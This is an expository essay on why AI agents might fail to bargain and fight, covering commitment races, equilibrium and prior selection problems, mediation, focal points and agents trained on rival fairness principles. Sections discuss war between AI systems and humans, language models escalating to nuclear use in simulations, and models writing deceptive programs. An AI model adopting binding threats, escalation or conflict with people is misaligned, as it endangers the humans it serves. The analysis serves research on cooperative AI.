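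A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made a more general objection. B adopts a fixed policy of resisting threats because it expects A to adapt and stop making them, but A could equally adopt a fixed policy of making threats because it expects B to adapt and give in. An argument for B's policy therefore has to show how B's position differs from A's. The commenter thought some differences might favour the target, such as cooperation among potential targets, but others could favour the threatener.

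If B follows Yudkowsky's rule, A ends up only slightly worse off for demanding 0.70 instead of its fair share of 0.625. Suppose A must choose its demand before seeing B's program, and thinks that 10% of opponents would accept 0.70 without resistance while the rest follow the rule. The larger demand is then worth 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.6325, which is more than the fair share. To deter A, the agents that follow the rule would have to accept the larger demand only about 58% of the time, or 25% if half of all opponents were soft. Agents that give in therefore force the others to refuse, and so fight, more often to deter unfair demands.

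Logical decision theory also lacks a complete mathematical form from which anyone can derive the rule. When one commenter asked for such a form, another recalled Yudkowsky describing this as an open problem.

### Commitment races

The incentive to make the other side adapt can lead to a *commitment race*, in which each agent tries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences risk this because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. In a game of Chicken between two such agents, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

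An agent moves "first" here if it commits before taking the other's commitment into account, even if the other committed years earlier. Reasoning carefully about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, because the agent may work out what the opponent has committed to and then have reason to yield.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war. The mismatch resembles the failed division of money between A and B, except that each system regards its position as a defence against exploitation.

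Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and commit to something better, because the advantage of committing early pushes them to act before they have thought enough. Even if costly fights are rare among humans, he says, they may not be rare among AI systems, which may find lasting and credible commitments much easier to make. A person can rarely be sure of keeping a vow of lifelong revenge, but an agent might only have to edit its code. He is not certain that the problem is large.

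### Reasonable agents from different places

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), argues that agents might disagree even without a race, because their developers trained them separately. He compares them to the American and Soviet governments, which came close to starting a nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 even though both would have regarded one as a catastrophe. He thinks superhuman intelligence would not have guaranteed the two leaders a safe outcome, because two problems are largely independent of bargaining skill.

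Two problems could keep even capable agents from reaching a deal. The first is the equilibrium selection problem, since each agent may follow a different but reasonable bargaining rule. The second is what Clifton called the prior selection problem. The standard theory assumes that parties with private information start from the same probabilities and know that they do. But if A thinks that a typical opponent is bluffing and B expects A to take its threats seriously, both can reason soundly and still go to war.

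An agent usually learns to bargain well with the kinds of agent it meets in training, but two agents from separate projects may have trained with very different partners. Torges finds a parallel in experiments on the ultimatum game. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Some studies also found less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. He considers this weak evidence, because the cause could be distrust of strangers rather than incompatible habits.

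More capable agents could try to agree on a bargaining rule before they bargain. But choosing between rules, such as Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, is also a bargaining problem, and so is choosing a method for making that choice. Torges calls these "incompatibility problems all the way down". He allows that many agents might reason their way to principles that both sides find acceptable, but sees no guarantee that training will favour this. He thinks human developers may find it easier to coordinate because they know less about which rule would benefit them.

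Because of the regress of rules for choosing rules, theory does not guarantee agreement, but agreement could still be likely. People have no final rule either, yet they often settle on a convention or an even split. Whether separately trained agents would settle on the same solution depends on what they have learned.

### If the agents can see and bind everything

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two agents that bargain through programs, and assumes that there is no hidden information and that every commitment is credible. Before bargaining starts, each agent can restrict the program it will use, choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or take time to think and develop new abilities. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. The agents either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands, in which case they do whatever their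 programs specify for a failed negotiation.

The programs can be sophisticated. One of DiGiovanni's examples demands everything if it can prove that the opponent would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. Since such agents could adapt to each other in many ways, we might expect them to avoid clashes. *Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) examines three ways they could try to do so.

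B could look at A's program before choosing its own. But if B looks, A can expect that B plans to adapt and will probably give in to a larger demand. So A has reason to write a program that demands more if B has looked. If A can't write this condition into its program, A can watch for B to look and then lock in a high demand.

Suppose A would demand 0.70 of the territory from a B that looked. B would then accept 0.30, since war is worth only 0.25 to it. If B instead commits to demanding 0.375 without looking, it gets either 0.375 or war. Let q be the probability B assigns to A's demand being compatible with its own. Not looking is better for B if:

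0.375q + 0.25(1 − q) > 0.30, so q > 0.4

If B thinks there is an even chance that the demands are compatible, it will commit blindly and accept a 50% risk of war. If war were worth only 0.05 to B, it would need to be at least 77% confident of compatibility to do so. More destructive wars therefore give B a stronger reason to look before committing. This supports the expectation that capable agents will usually avoid catastrophe, but an agent that is confident enough will still be tempted to commit without looking.

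A would also prefer B to look and accept 0.625 rather than commit blindly to something incompatible, so A would gain from being known not to penalise looking. But B decides whether to look before seeing A's program, so a lenient program can encourage B to look only if B already expects leniency. Reputation could make leniency worthwhile, but DiGiovanni's model covers a single interaction between two agents and does not explicitly include reputation.

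B could also commit without looking to a program that makes an initial demand and lowers it if it clashes with A's. As before, this gives A an incentive to demand more, so B may prefer a program that doesn't back down. A renegotiation program, one kind of safe Pareto improvement, avoids giving A this incentive because it concedes nothing extra to an opponent that raised its demand in response to the program.

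Agents might still agree reliably if their decision procedures were so similar that each could treat its own choice as determining the other's. If A chose a fair demand, it could then conclude that B had done the same. DiGiovanni objects that sharing a decision theory is not enough. Two agents could follow logical decision theory but model the dispute differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have received different information by the time they commit.

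Even partial similarity can affect the agents' choices. In the insist-or-concede game, suppose A thinks there is a probability s that B will make the same choice as A because they share a procedure, and that otherwise B is equally likely to insist or concede. A expects 0.60 − 0.10s from insisting and 0.5875 + 0.0375s from conceding, so it concedes if s is above about 9%. If A thinks that a B with a different procedure would insist only 20% of the time, s has to exceed about 29%. A modest chance of shared reasoning could prevent many fights, but only if both agents count it as a reason to concede. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause would ignore s and insist in both cases.

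DiGiovanni concludes that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, even for agents that can read each other's code and keep every promise. He does not claim that conflict is inevitable, or that a rational agent must risk it.

### Should we assume an equilibrium?

Programs allow so many possible strategies that an agent could easily guess wrong about its opponent's and fail to play its part in a Nash equilibrium. Rational agents are usually expected to gather information until their beliefs are accurate, but DiGiovanni argues that they may have an incentive not to. In the looking example, B may choose to remain uncertain because learning A's strategy would leave it with a worse deal. He therefore thinks we should not assume equilibrium at all in such cases.

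One reply is that agents can learn to predict each other from past behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational learners in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may be a poor guide to a new dispute with much higher stakes. B's earlier decisions also depended on what B believed about other agents at the time, and those beliefs may have changed. A has to extrapolate from this record, and could reasonably do so in several ways.

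Another reply is that a rational agent can predict its opponent by imagining itself in the opponent's position. The economist David Pearce questioned this argument in 1984 because it assumes that the opponent has only one rational choice. If there are several, he wrote, "expectations may be mismatched". DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several groups of rational agents, each able to predict its own members but not the others.

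A third defence is that people's behaviour fits equilibrium predictions. DiGiovanni disputes this, and some bargaining experiments, such as Carrillo and Palfrey's, support him.

DiGiovanni proposes asking instead what each agent might believe about the other, why, and what it would then do. This explains more clearly how a mismatch happens, but makes predictions harder. In the looking example, B's choice depends on whether q is above 0.4, and the theory does not specify q. DiGiovanni accepts that such beliefs are difficult to forecast, but argues that assuming equilibrium for convenience would not make the forecasts more accurate.

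### Could we leave the problem to the AI systems?

In the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a reader called interstice suggested that agents could avoid the problem by changing how they make decisions. Even an agent that considers only what its choices cause would see that it can benefit from committing to act like a follower of logical decision theory. If all capable agents make this commitment, they may no longer have trouble bargaining.

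DiGiovanni replied that such a commitment benefits an agent when others see it and treat the agent better as a result. That benefit gives an agent no reason to moderate a demand the other side won't see before making its own. Interstice added that an agent might demand less because it has evidence that most opponents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that this was an important possibility, but pointed out that the same reasoning can favour aggression. If some opponents have already committed to high demands, insisting on a fair share is also risky.

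Interstice then asked why humans should work on this at all, since future AI systems would be better at decision theory and would have strong reasons to solve it. DiGiovanni thought humans could safely leave some of the work to those systems, but gave reasons not to leave all of it. Early systems might have to bargain before they have thought much about commitments, and skill at other tasks may not carry over. Their developers might also build in a bad bargaining policy that more capable successors cannot undo.

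Neither side of this debate has measured how similar advanced agents' bargaining procedures will be. DiGiovanni gives good reasons to doubt that convergence is certain, but not to expect frequent war. In his 2023 post, he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

### Conflict between AI systems and people

These arguments concern agents that can verify each other's code. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities, where neither side can count on such verification. He uses the bargaining model of war and concludes that both of Fearon's main causes are especially likely to arise.

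Hidden information is a problem because humans find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Rapid jumps in AI capability could also create commitment problems. People who expected an AI system to become much stronger within a year could have a reason to act early, as a declining state does in a preventive war, and the system could have trouble convincing them that it would keep a promise of restraint.

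Goldstein also argues that humans and AI systems may lack shared focal points for limiting a conflict, such as the borders and conventions that human armies recognise. He treats this as a commitment problem, but it is also an equilibrium selection problem, since the two sides may fail to settle on the same limit even if both want one. His remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. He identifies conditions that would make war more likely but does not estimate its probability.

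### Experiments with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to counter-escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had high credibility.

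This counts against the idea that skill at strategic reasoning is enough to produce restraint, since the models reasoned at length about each other's beliefs and intentions. But there were only 21 games, and a model playing a national leader in a fictional crisis may be imitating the stories and strategy books in its training data. The models could signal what they would do and build a reputation for doing it, but they could not read each other's code or make binding promises about their later moves. The high rate of escalation is therefore weak evidence about agents that can do both.

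Results from ordinary negotiation are milder. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations. Agents with a warm style reached deals more often, and dominant agents claimed more of the value when there was a deal. This resembles the risk-return trade-off in Fearon's model. The results depend on the instructions people wrote, so they don't show how the agents would bargain on their own.

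*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, comes closer to the theory. Language models submitted programs instead of moves, and each could read the other's code. Some programs were cooperative, while others were written to maximise their own payoff or deceive the opponent. The models could revise their programs as play continued, so a program bound the model that wrote it only briefly. An agent making one irrevocable commitment faces a different choice, because it cannot correct a mismatch in the next round.

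A direct test would give agents several workable deals, let them choose whether to inspect each other's programs, and make the chosen programs final. The experimenter could record what each agent expected and how often their demands clashed. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans narrower tests of whether current models make bargaining mistakes that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) says clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it does not settle how well evidence from current systems will apply to future ones.

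## Designs that help agents reach an agreement

Governments and AI developers can appoint a mediator, inspect weapons, hand territory over in stages or settle on a dividing line in advance, rather than rely on the bargainers' own reasoning to produce a deal. Each of these helps with a particular obstacle and may do nothing about the others. For example, inspectors cannot settle a dispute between states that already know each other's strength but want different terms, and an obvious dividing line does not make a promise harder to break.

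### The limit set by hidden information

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. They proved that no bargaining procedure can make the two trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. The proof assumes that either side may refuse to take part, that no outsider subsidises the deal, and that it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both.

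They only had to consider procedures in which both sides report their valuations honestly, because such a procedure can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game. A coordinator could ask each party in confidence for its valuation, work out what that party would have done in the equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither would gain by lying, because a profitable lie would correspond to a profitable change of strategy in the original game. This result is called the *revelation principle*.

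Getting a buyer and seller to report their valuations honestly and trade whenever the buyer values the object more requires a subsidy. The buyer has no reason to understate his valuation if the price he pays is the seller's reported valuation, and the seller has no reason to exaggerate hers if she receives the buyer's. But if she values the object at 0.4 and he values it at 0.7, he pays 0.4, she receives 0.7, and someone else must supply the missing 0.3. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can achieve the same result with a smaller subsidy.

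Without a subsidy, the two can do no better in this case than to each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of her valuation plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of his plus 1/12, so they trade only if his valuation exceeds hers by at least 1/4. If she values the item at 0.40 and he values it at 0.60, she asks for 0.517 and he offers 0.483, and they miss a deal that would have suited both. On average they miss 44% of worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones.

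The result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller values the object at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that the value of the object and the value of money add up, and find that efficient trade is sometimes possible.

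The theorem also does not apply when a deal that suits both sides is certain to exist. In the earlier dispute, where A did not know B's cost of war, any share for A between 0.50 and 0.65 was better for both than fighting, whatever B's cost. A rule that gave A 0.60 would have kept the peace without B having to reveal its cost. War was possible only because A could set the terms. A would oppose such a rule because it expected 0.675 from the risky demand.

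### What a mediator can add

Hidden strength is harder to deal with than hidden costs because it affects what both sides can expect from a war. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who has no money, no private information and no power to enforce anything, but who can still help by hearing each side in confidence.

Suppose two parties dispute a stake worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War shrinks the stake to 0.70. A strong party takes all of this from a weak one, and equally matched parties get 0.35 each. A strong party that does not know its opponent's strength expects 0.525 from war, so it refuses an even split. The best mediator first asks each party in private how strong it is and then acts as follows:

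| Private reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.70 for the strong party with probability 5/8, otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split half the time, otherwise withdraws, and war follows |

A weak party expects 0.4375 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, so it has no reason to lie. A strong party that is offered an even split cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so the strong party expects 3/7 × 0.70 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.50 from war. This equals its half of the split, so it gains nothing by refusing. War occurs only when both parties are strong and the mediator withdraws, which happens an eighth of the time.

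If the parties talked directly, a weak party that admitted its weakness would always face a demand for 0.70. This would make bluffing more tempting, so deterring it would take a greater risk of war when both parties claim to be strong. In the best truthful equilibrium, two parties that claim to be strong fight 80% of the time, and the overall risk of war rises from 12.5% to 20%.

An arbitrator who could impose terms would do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would give a strong party 0.625 against a weak one, which the strong party would reject if it were free to fight. The mediator gives the strong party the same amount on average by sometimes proposing 0.70 and sometimes 0.50.

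But the mediator must be willing to walk away. A mediator who always kept looking for a deal would remove the penalty that keeps weak parties honest, and Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that such a mediator may be no more effective than direct talks. They also note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in confidential mediation when the parties hide their costs of war rather than their strength.

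In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested this mediator on 144 subjects, mostly students. Half played with the payoffs and odds above, and half played a version in which only a third of players were strong. A computer acted as the mediator and followed the optimal rule, which subjects could see on a screen. When half of the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the computer but only 31% of the time to each other. In the other version, the figures were 64% and 30%.

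But there was no significant difference in how often they made peace. In theory, 87.5% of pairs should make peace when half of players are strong, but the observed rate was well below that. One reason is that the best equilibrium is fragile. If one weak player in ten falsely claims to be strong, a strong player offered an even split can expect 0.503 from war and should refuse. The game also has other equilibria with less honesty and more war, so a mediator designed to overcome hidden information still depends on players expecting the same equilibrium. The subjects were not choosing at random, and their departures from the best strategy usually reduced their own payoffs only slightly, but together these departures caused many more conflicts.

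In another part of the experiment, students acted as mediators. They could not commit to withdrawing, and their pairs made peace least often, although the difference was small. A professional mediator with a reputation to protect might do better.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

AI agents may not need a mediator if they can prove facts about themselves. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result assumes that parties can only make claims, so it does not cover agents that can show evidence. However, the other side could use what it learns against them.

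In the earlier dispute, B's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.25 and A demands 0.85. Suppose a low-cost B could prove its cost only by letting A inspect its defences, which would raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. A could then safely demand 0.85 from a low-cost B too. That would leave B only 0.15, so it prefers to say nothing and fight for an expected 0.35.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can make disclosure conditional on what the other agent has committed to. In the example, A could commit to a program that demands only 0.62 from a B that proves its cost is low, and that never exploits what B discloses. B's program would disclose only to a program with this commitment. Nobody would fight, and a low-cost B would get 0.38 instead of 0.35. A would get 0.62 from a low-cost B instead of 0.50, and would still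 get 0.85 from a high-cost B, so A's average would rise from 0.675 to 0.735.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, which shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, and give conditions under which these include outcomes that waste nothing. They also describe programs that could reach such outcomes. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), such a program usually simulates the other one, keeps to the agreement if the other does, and otherwise punishes it as severely as possible. With a small probability, it skips the simulation and keeps to the agreement. Without this exception, each program would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

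This is a proof about idealised programs rather than a trial with real agents. A must be able to show that neither it nor any successor will use the information, which may be much harder than showing what its current code demands. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that being able to prove things can also be a disadvantage, because in some equilibria a party does worse than it would if it could prove nothing.

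The folk theorem also doesn't determine which terms the agents will agree on. Any demand from 0.50 to 0.65 would be better than war for both A and a low-cost B. But if A's program commits to demanding no more than 0.64, while B's discloses only to programs that demand at most 0.60, B discloses nothing and they fight.

### Making promises harder to break

When a commitment problem prevents agreement, a design has to reduce what a party gains by breaking its word. Monitoring does this by shortening the time a cheater can profit before the other side responds. It works only if the response hurts the cheater, so inspectors are of little use to a state that cannot retaliate once its rival has grown strong.

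A *third-party guarantee* adds an outside penalty for breaking a deal. In the earlier two-period model of preventive war, A would give up its plan to attack if it could hold all the territory in the first period and half in the second. But B could get 0.7 by fighting in the second period and only 0.5 by keeping to this deal. A guarantor could therefore prevent the war by threatening B with a penalty slightly above 0.2. The guarantor does not have to defeat B, but both states must believe that it would impose the penalty.

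Barbara Walter examined civil wars between 1940 and 1990 in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement and usually failed otherwise. Outsiders may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising, so the guarantees probably account for only part of the difference. A weak guarantee can fail badly. The United Nations sent peacekeepers to Rwanda after the peace accords of 1993, but they had neither the numbers nor the mandate to stop the genocide the following year.

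*Gradual transfers* limit how much either party can gain by cheating at once. Suppose two parties exchange concessions worth 1 in total to the giver and 1.5 to the receiver. If one delivers everything first, the other can gain 1 by delivering nothing, so it will keep its word only if good relations afterwards are worth at least 1 to it. If they exchange in ten equal steps, a party can never gain more than 0.1 by stopping, so future relations worth 0.1 are enough. Future relations must still be worth something, since otherwise a party would cheat at the last step and the other, foreseeing this, would stop earlier. Gradual transfers also do not help when a single small step shifts power sharply, as in Fearon's example of the river crossing.

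Egypt and Israel combined all three methods in the Sinai. Under their 1979 peace treaty, Israel withdrew from the peninsula in stages over three years. The two countries exchanged ambassadors after the first major withdrawal, more than two years before Israel left completely. The treaty limited the forces that each could keep near the border, and an international force organised by the United States has monitored those limits since 1982. The monitoring gave Israel warning of any Egyptian build-up, and the staged withdrawal gave Egypt a reason to keep the peace until it had all its land back. The treaty has lasted, but both governments also had reasons to keep it because they received large amounts of American aid, so we can't tell from this case how much the staging and monitoring achieved.

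### Focal points

None of these methods determines which deal the parties should choose. Schelling argued that people often choose the one that stands out, which is called a *focal point*. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, many named Grand Central Station. The payoffs didn't favour it, but each person expected others to think of it.

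If a river crosses the disputed territory with 0.60 of it on A's side, both states may expect the river to become the border. Every division in the bargaining range is already an equilibrium, so this shared expectation is enough to make both states accept it. Schelling also thought that a focal point could come from the payoffs, as with an even split, or from earlier discussions and shared history.

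*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how well prominent labels help players coordinate when they want different outcomes. Two players each chose a label without communicating, and earned money only if they chose the same one. When any match paid both players the same amount, they often both chose the more prominent label. When each label paid a different player slightly more, prominence had much less effect, and the players often failed to match.

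A hypothetical example shows how large the loss can be. If 90% of players choose the prominent label, two players match 82% of the time. Now suppose one label pays the first player $10.20 and the second $10, and the other label reverses the amounts. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses the label that pays them more about half the time. The 20-cent difference therefore lowers the match rate to about 50%, and each player loses about $10 whenever they fail to match.

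Crawford and colleagues think that *level-k* reasoning may explain the pattern better than equilibrium does. A level-k player assumes that others reason one step less than it does. One player might choose the label that gives it the higher payoff, while another expects this and gives way. Two players fail to match if both insist on their preferred label or both give way.

Larger stakes do not seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that as the stakes rose, people coordinated more on the prominent label when their payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. The stakes in these experiments were modest and the players could not talk, so the results apply better to agents that must commit without communicating than to governments in a long negotiation.

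In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*, Isoni and co-authors (2013) used a setting closer to bargaining. Players who could not communicate claimed valuable objects laid out on a screen, and each object's position suggested who should take it. These cues helped players avoid conflicting claims even when their interests differed, though less than when their interests were aligned. Focal points can therefore help agents bargain, but a cue that works between friendly agents may not work between rivals.

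### Old borders and legal claims

States also appear to use focal points. In *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011), David Carter and Hein Goemans found that international borders created during the twentieth century were less likely to lead to territorial disputes if they followed earlier administrative lines, such as those between provinces or colonies. They argue that the old lines coordinate people's expectations about where one state ends and the other begins.

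African governments relied on this in 1964, when most members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. Many of those borders divided ethnic groups and suited nobody perfectly. But if governments had begun to discuss which ones to move, every border on the continent could have become negotiable.

Carter and Goemans's result has other possible explanations. Roads, police forces and tax offices often already stop at a provincial boundary, which makes it cheaper to administer as a border than a new line. Governments on good terms may also find it easier to accept an old line. We would expect this correlation if focal points matter, but it does not isolate their effect.

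In a similar study of law, *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* (2011), Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel found that territorial disputes since 1945 were more likely to end in a peaceful settlement when one state had a clearly stronger legal claim. The law can then provide a focal point by favouring one outcome. If both claims are respectable, each government can cite the principle that favours it, which leaves two focal points. A strong claim may also help because a leader can more easily justify a concession to the public by saying that the law required it, and because other states may punish a government that ignores a clear ruling.

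These field results are more encouraging than the laboratory ones, although the stakes for states are far larger and less equal. States have years to talk, and outsiders can support the prominent solution. AI agents that meet once and commit quickly would have neither advantage unless their developers provided it.

### When developers share a goal

Developers could try to provide a focal point by agreeing on what their agents should aim for, but Clifton explains why this may not be enough. He treats each developer's choice of agent as a move in a game. Ideally, the agents would maximise a shared measure of total benefit and fairness, and no developer could gain by deploying a different agent. But many combinations of agents can meet both conditions, and an agent from one combination may do very badly with an agent from another.

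Developers face an equilibrium selection problem. In Clifton's example, two agents play an unequal version of Chicken repeatedly. If they take turns giving way, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5 per round. If they give way in a ratio of twelve to seven, each averages about 0.9. Both arrangements seem fair in some sense, and agents can enforce either by punishing departures from it. But an agent trained for turn-taking may punish the other's attempt to equalise payoffs as cheating. Even developers who agree on the division may train their agents to reach it in a different order or to punish mistakes differently.

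Agents that agree on the terms can still face the prior selection problem, because they may start from different probabilities for some hidden fact. Suppose one agent threatens another with a loss of 10 unless it gives up 2, and the target does not know whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. The target should give in if it thinks the probability that the threatener is bound is above 0.2.

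If both agents assign a probability of 0.5 to such a threat being genuine, the target gives in. If both use 0.1, the threatener knows that the target would refuse, so it makes no threat. But if the threatener assumes that the target uses 0.5 while the target uses 0.1, the threatener binds itself to carry out the threat, the target refuses, and both suffer. Neither probability is obviously unreasonable, and the agents may have little evidence on how often such threats are genuine.

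Asking the agents for their probabilities would not help much, because the target would gain by reporting a low one. Clifton suggests that developers agree on a method for calculating the probability from evidence that both agents can see. Developers who cannot coordinate their agents' whole design could at least agree on a procedure for the most dangerous encounters. Building a single agent together would avoid both problems, but rivals may not trust each other enough to do that.

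One commenter on Clifton's post thought it simpler to say that neither agent knows enough about its partner, and preferred methods that also work with partners who make mistakes. Such methods would help, but developers can sometimes also tell each other in advance how their agents will behave. Clifton's argument also implies that a developer cannot establish that an agent bargains safely by testing it alone or against copies of itself.

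### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested part of this argument in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They trained pairs of small learning agents separately, then had agents from different pairs play together. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate, the separately trained agents usually cooperated. In unequal bargaining problems, they did somewhat worse if they had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones.

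In one of the games, two players each choose option X or Y and get nothing unless they match. Matching on X pays them 4 and 1, and matching on Y pays them 2 each. X gives the higher total, and Y gives the more equal result. Letting one coin toss decide between X and Y pays them 3 and 1.5 on average. Nash's rule selects the coin toss because it gives the largest product of the two players' average payoffs. Each of these three choices follows from an impartial principle, so the players can fail to match even if neither is selfish.

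In another game, two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. Some coins required cooperation but benefited one player more, while others compensated the player who benefited less. One type of agent maximised the total payoff, and the other also tried to limit inequality. A score of 1 was the best result by one of these two standards. Two agents that maximised only the total scored 0.82, and two that also tried to limit inequality scored 0.95. When the first player maximised only the total and the second also tried to limit inequality, they scored 0.12.

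With the roles reversed, the mixed pair scored 0.92, probably because each agent, following its own principle, then asked for less than the other was willing to give. This happens in the division of money when A follows Nash's rule and B follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Different ideas of fairness therefore cause conflict only when they lead to incompatible demands. In the bad pairing, the agents also tended to treat each other's attempts to be fair as cheating and punish them.

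Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several principles. Such an agent first checks whether its partner is following a different acceptable principle. If so, it picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that no principle on the list would justify. The score in the bad pairing rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player accepted both principles, and to 0.91 when the first player did. In the matching game, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no principle in common.

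These agents were simple networks that knew each other's payoffs, chose from a list their designers had written, and could not discuss anything. Stastny and colleagues suggested that later agents might learn to deliberate together about which principle to use. Language models can now hold such discussions, but none of the experiments in the previous section repeats the 2021 comparison by training agents separately on rival principles and then checking whether talking resolves the disagreement. In theoretical work, DiGiovanni and colleagues have instead looked for ways to limit the harm when agents choose incompatible programs.

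### Why a rule can bring the problem back

Agents that accept several principles are easier to exploit. If one agent accepts either X or Y and the other accepts only Y, they settle on Y. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off between flexibility and resistance to exploitation is unavoidable in such games. If each agent's policy is part of an equilibrium for its own principle, neither agent can get more when the principles differ than the worse of its two equilibrium payoffs. In the matching game, the limits are 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. An agent can do better than this against partners with other principles only by making concessions, which others can exploit by taking a harder line.

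The developers' choice between a rigid agent and a flexible one therefore has a familiar structure. Suppose that a rigid agent accepts only the option it prefers, and that two flexible agents end up at X half the time and at Y half the time:

| | Second agent rigid | Second agent flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent rigid** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First agent flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

*The first agent's payoff comes first in each cell.*

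Each developer wants a rigid agent unless the other's is rigid, in which case it wants a flexible one. The developers are playing the insist-or-concede game again, this time over how to settle disagreements about fairness. Adding another rule to resolve those disagreements would lead to the regress that Torges described.

Two developers can break this pattern by choosing a rule before they know which position their agents will occupy. If each position is equally likely, X is worth an average of 2.5 to each developer and Y is worth 2, so both prefer X and have no bargaining problem. Both still prefer X as long as each expects to be in the favoured position more than a third of the time. If one expects to hold it in 80% of encounters, X is worth 3.4 to that developer and 1.6 to the other, who prefers Y, so the bargaining problem returns.

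## Designs that make failed bargaining less costly

If agents can bargain over every rule for choosing an agreement, some demands will clash whatever designers do. Other designs prepare for that possibility by reducing the damage when demands are incompatible, without changing what the agents demand.

### Why cheaper war can make things worse

The obvious way to reduce the damage is to make fighting less destructive. Suppose a ban on certain weapons cuts each side's cost of war in the insist-or-concede game by 60%, from 0.10 to 0.04 for A and from 0.15 to 0.06 for B.

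| | B insists | B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0.56, 0.34 (war) | 0.70, 0.30 |
| **A concedes** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.625, 0.375 |

*A's payoff comes first in each cell.*

War is now slightly better for each side than the other's preferred deal. A gets 0.56 from war and 0.55 from conceding when B insists, while B gets 0.34 from war and 0.30 from conceding when A insists. Each side therefore does best to insist whatever the other does. They now always fight and lose 0.10, whereas in the mixed equilibrium of the original game they fought 36% of the time and lost 0.09 on average.

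A smaller cut in costs can do more harm. If costs fall by only 20%, the game still has a mixed equilibrium, but A insists 79% of the time and B 71%. They fight in 56% of disputes and lose 0.113 on average, and both are worse off than before the ban. When both sides always insist, the ban reduces the average loss only if it cuts costs by more than 64%.

The result is this stark because only two deals are available, and a 60% cut shrinks the bargaining range to between 0.56 and 0.66, which excludes both. If A and B could divide the territory freely, they could still settle, but they would have a narrower range of deals to choose from and less to lose by holding out.

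Suppose instead that war becomes 60% less destructive but each side still insists with probability 0.6, as before. They fight 36% of the time and lose only 0.10 in each war. A's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to about 0.602, and B's from 0.33 to about 0.362. The design problem is to get this result even though less destructive wars give both sides a reason to demand more.

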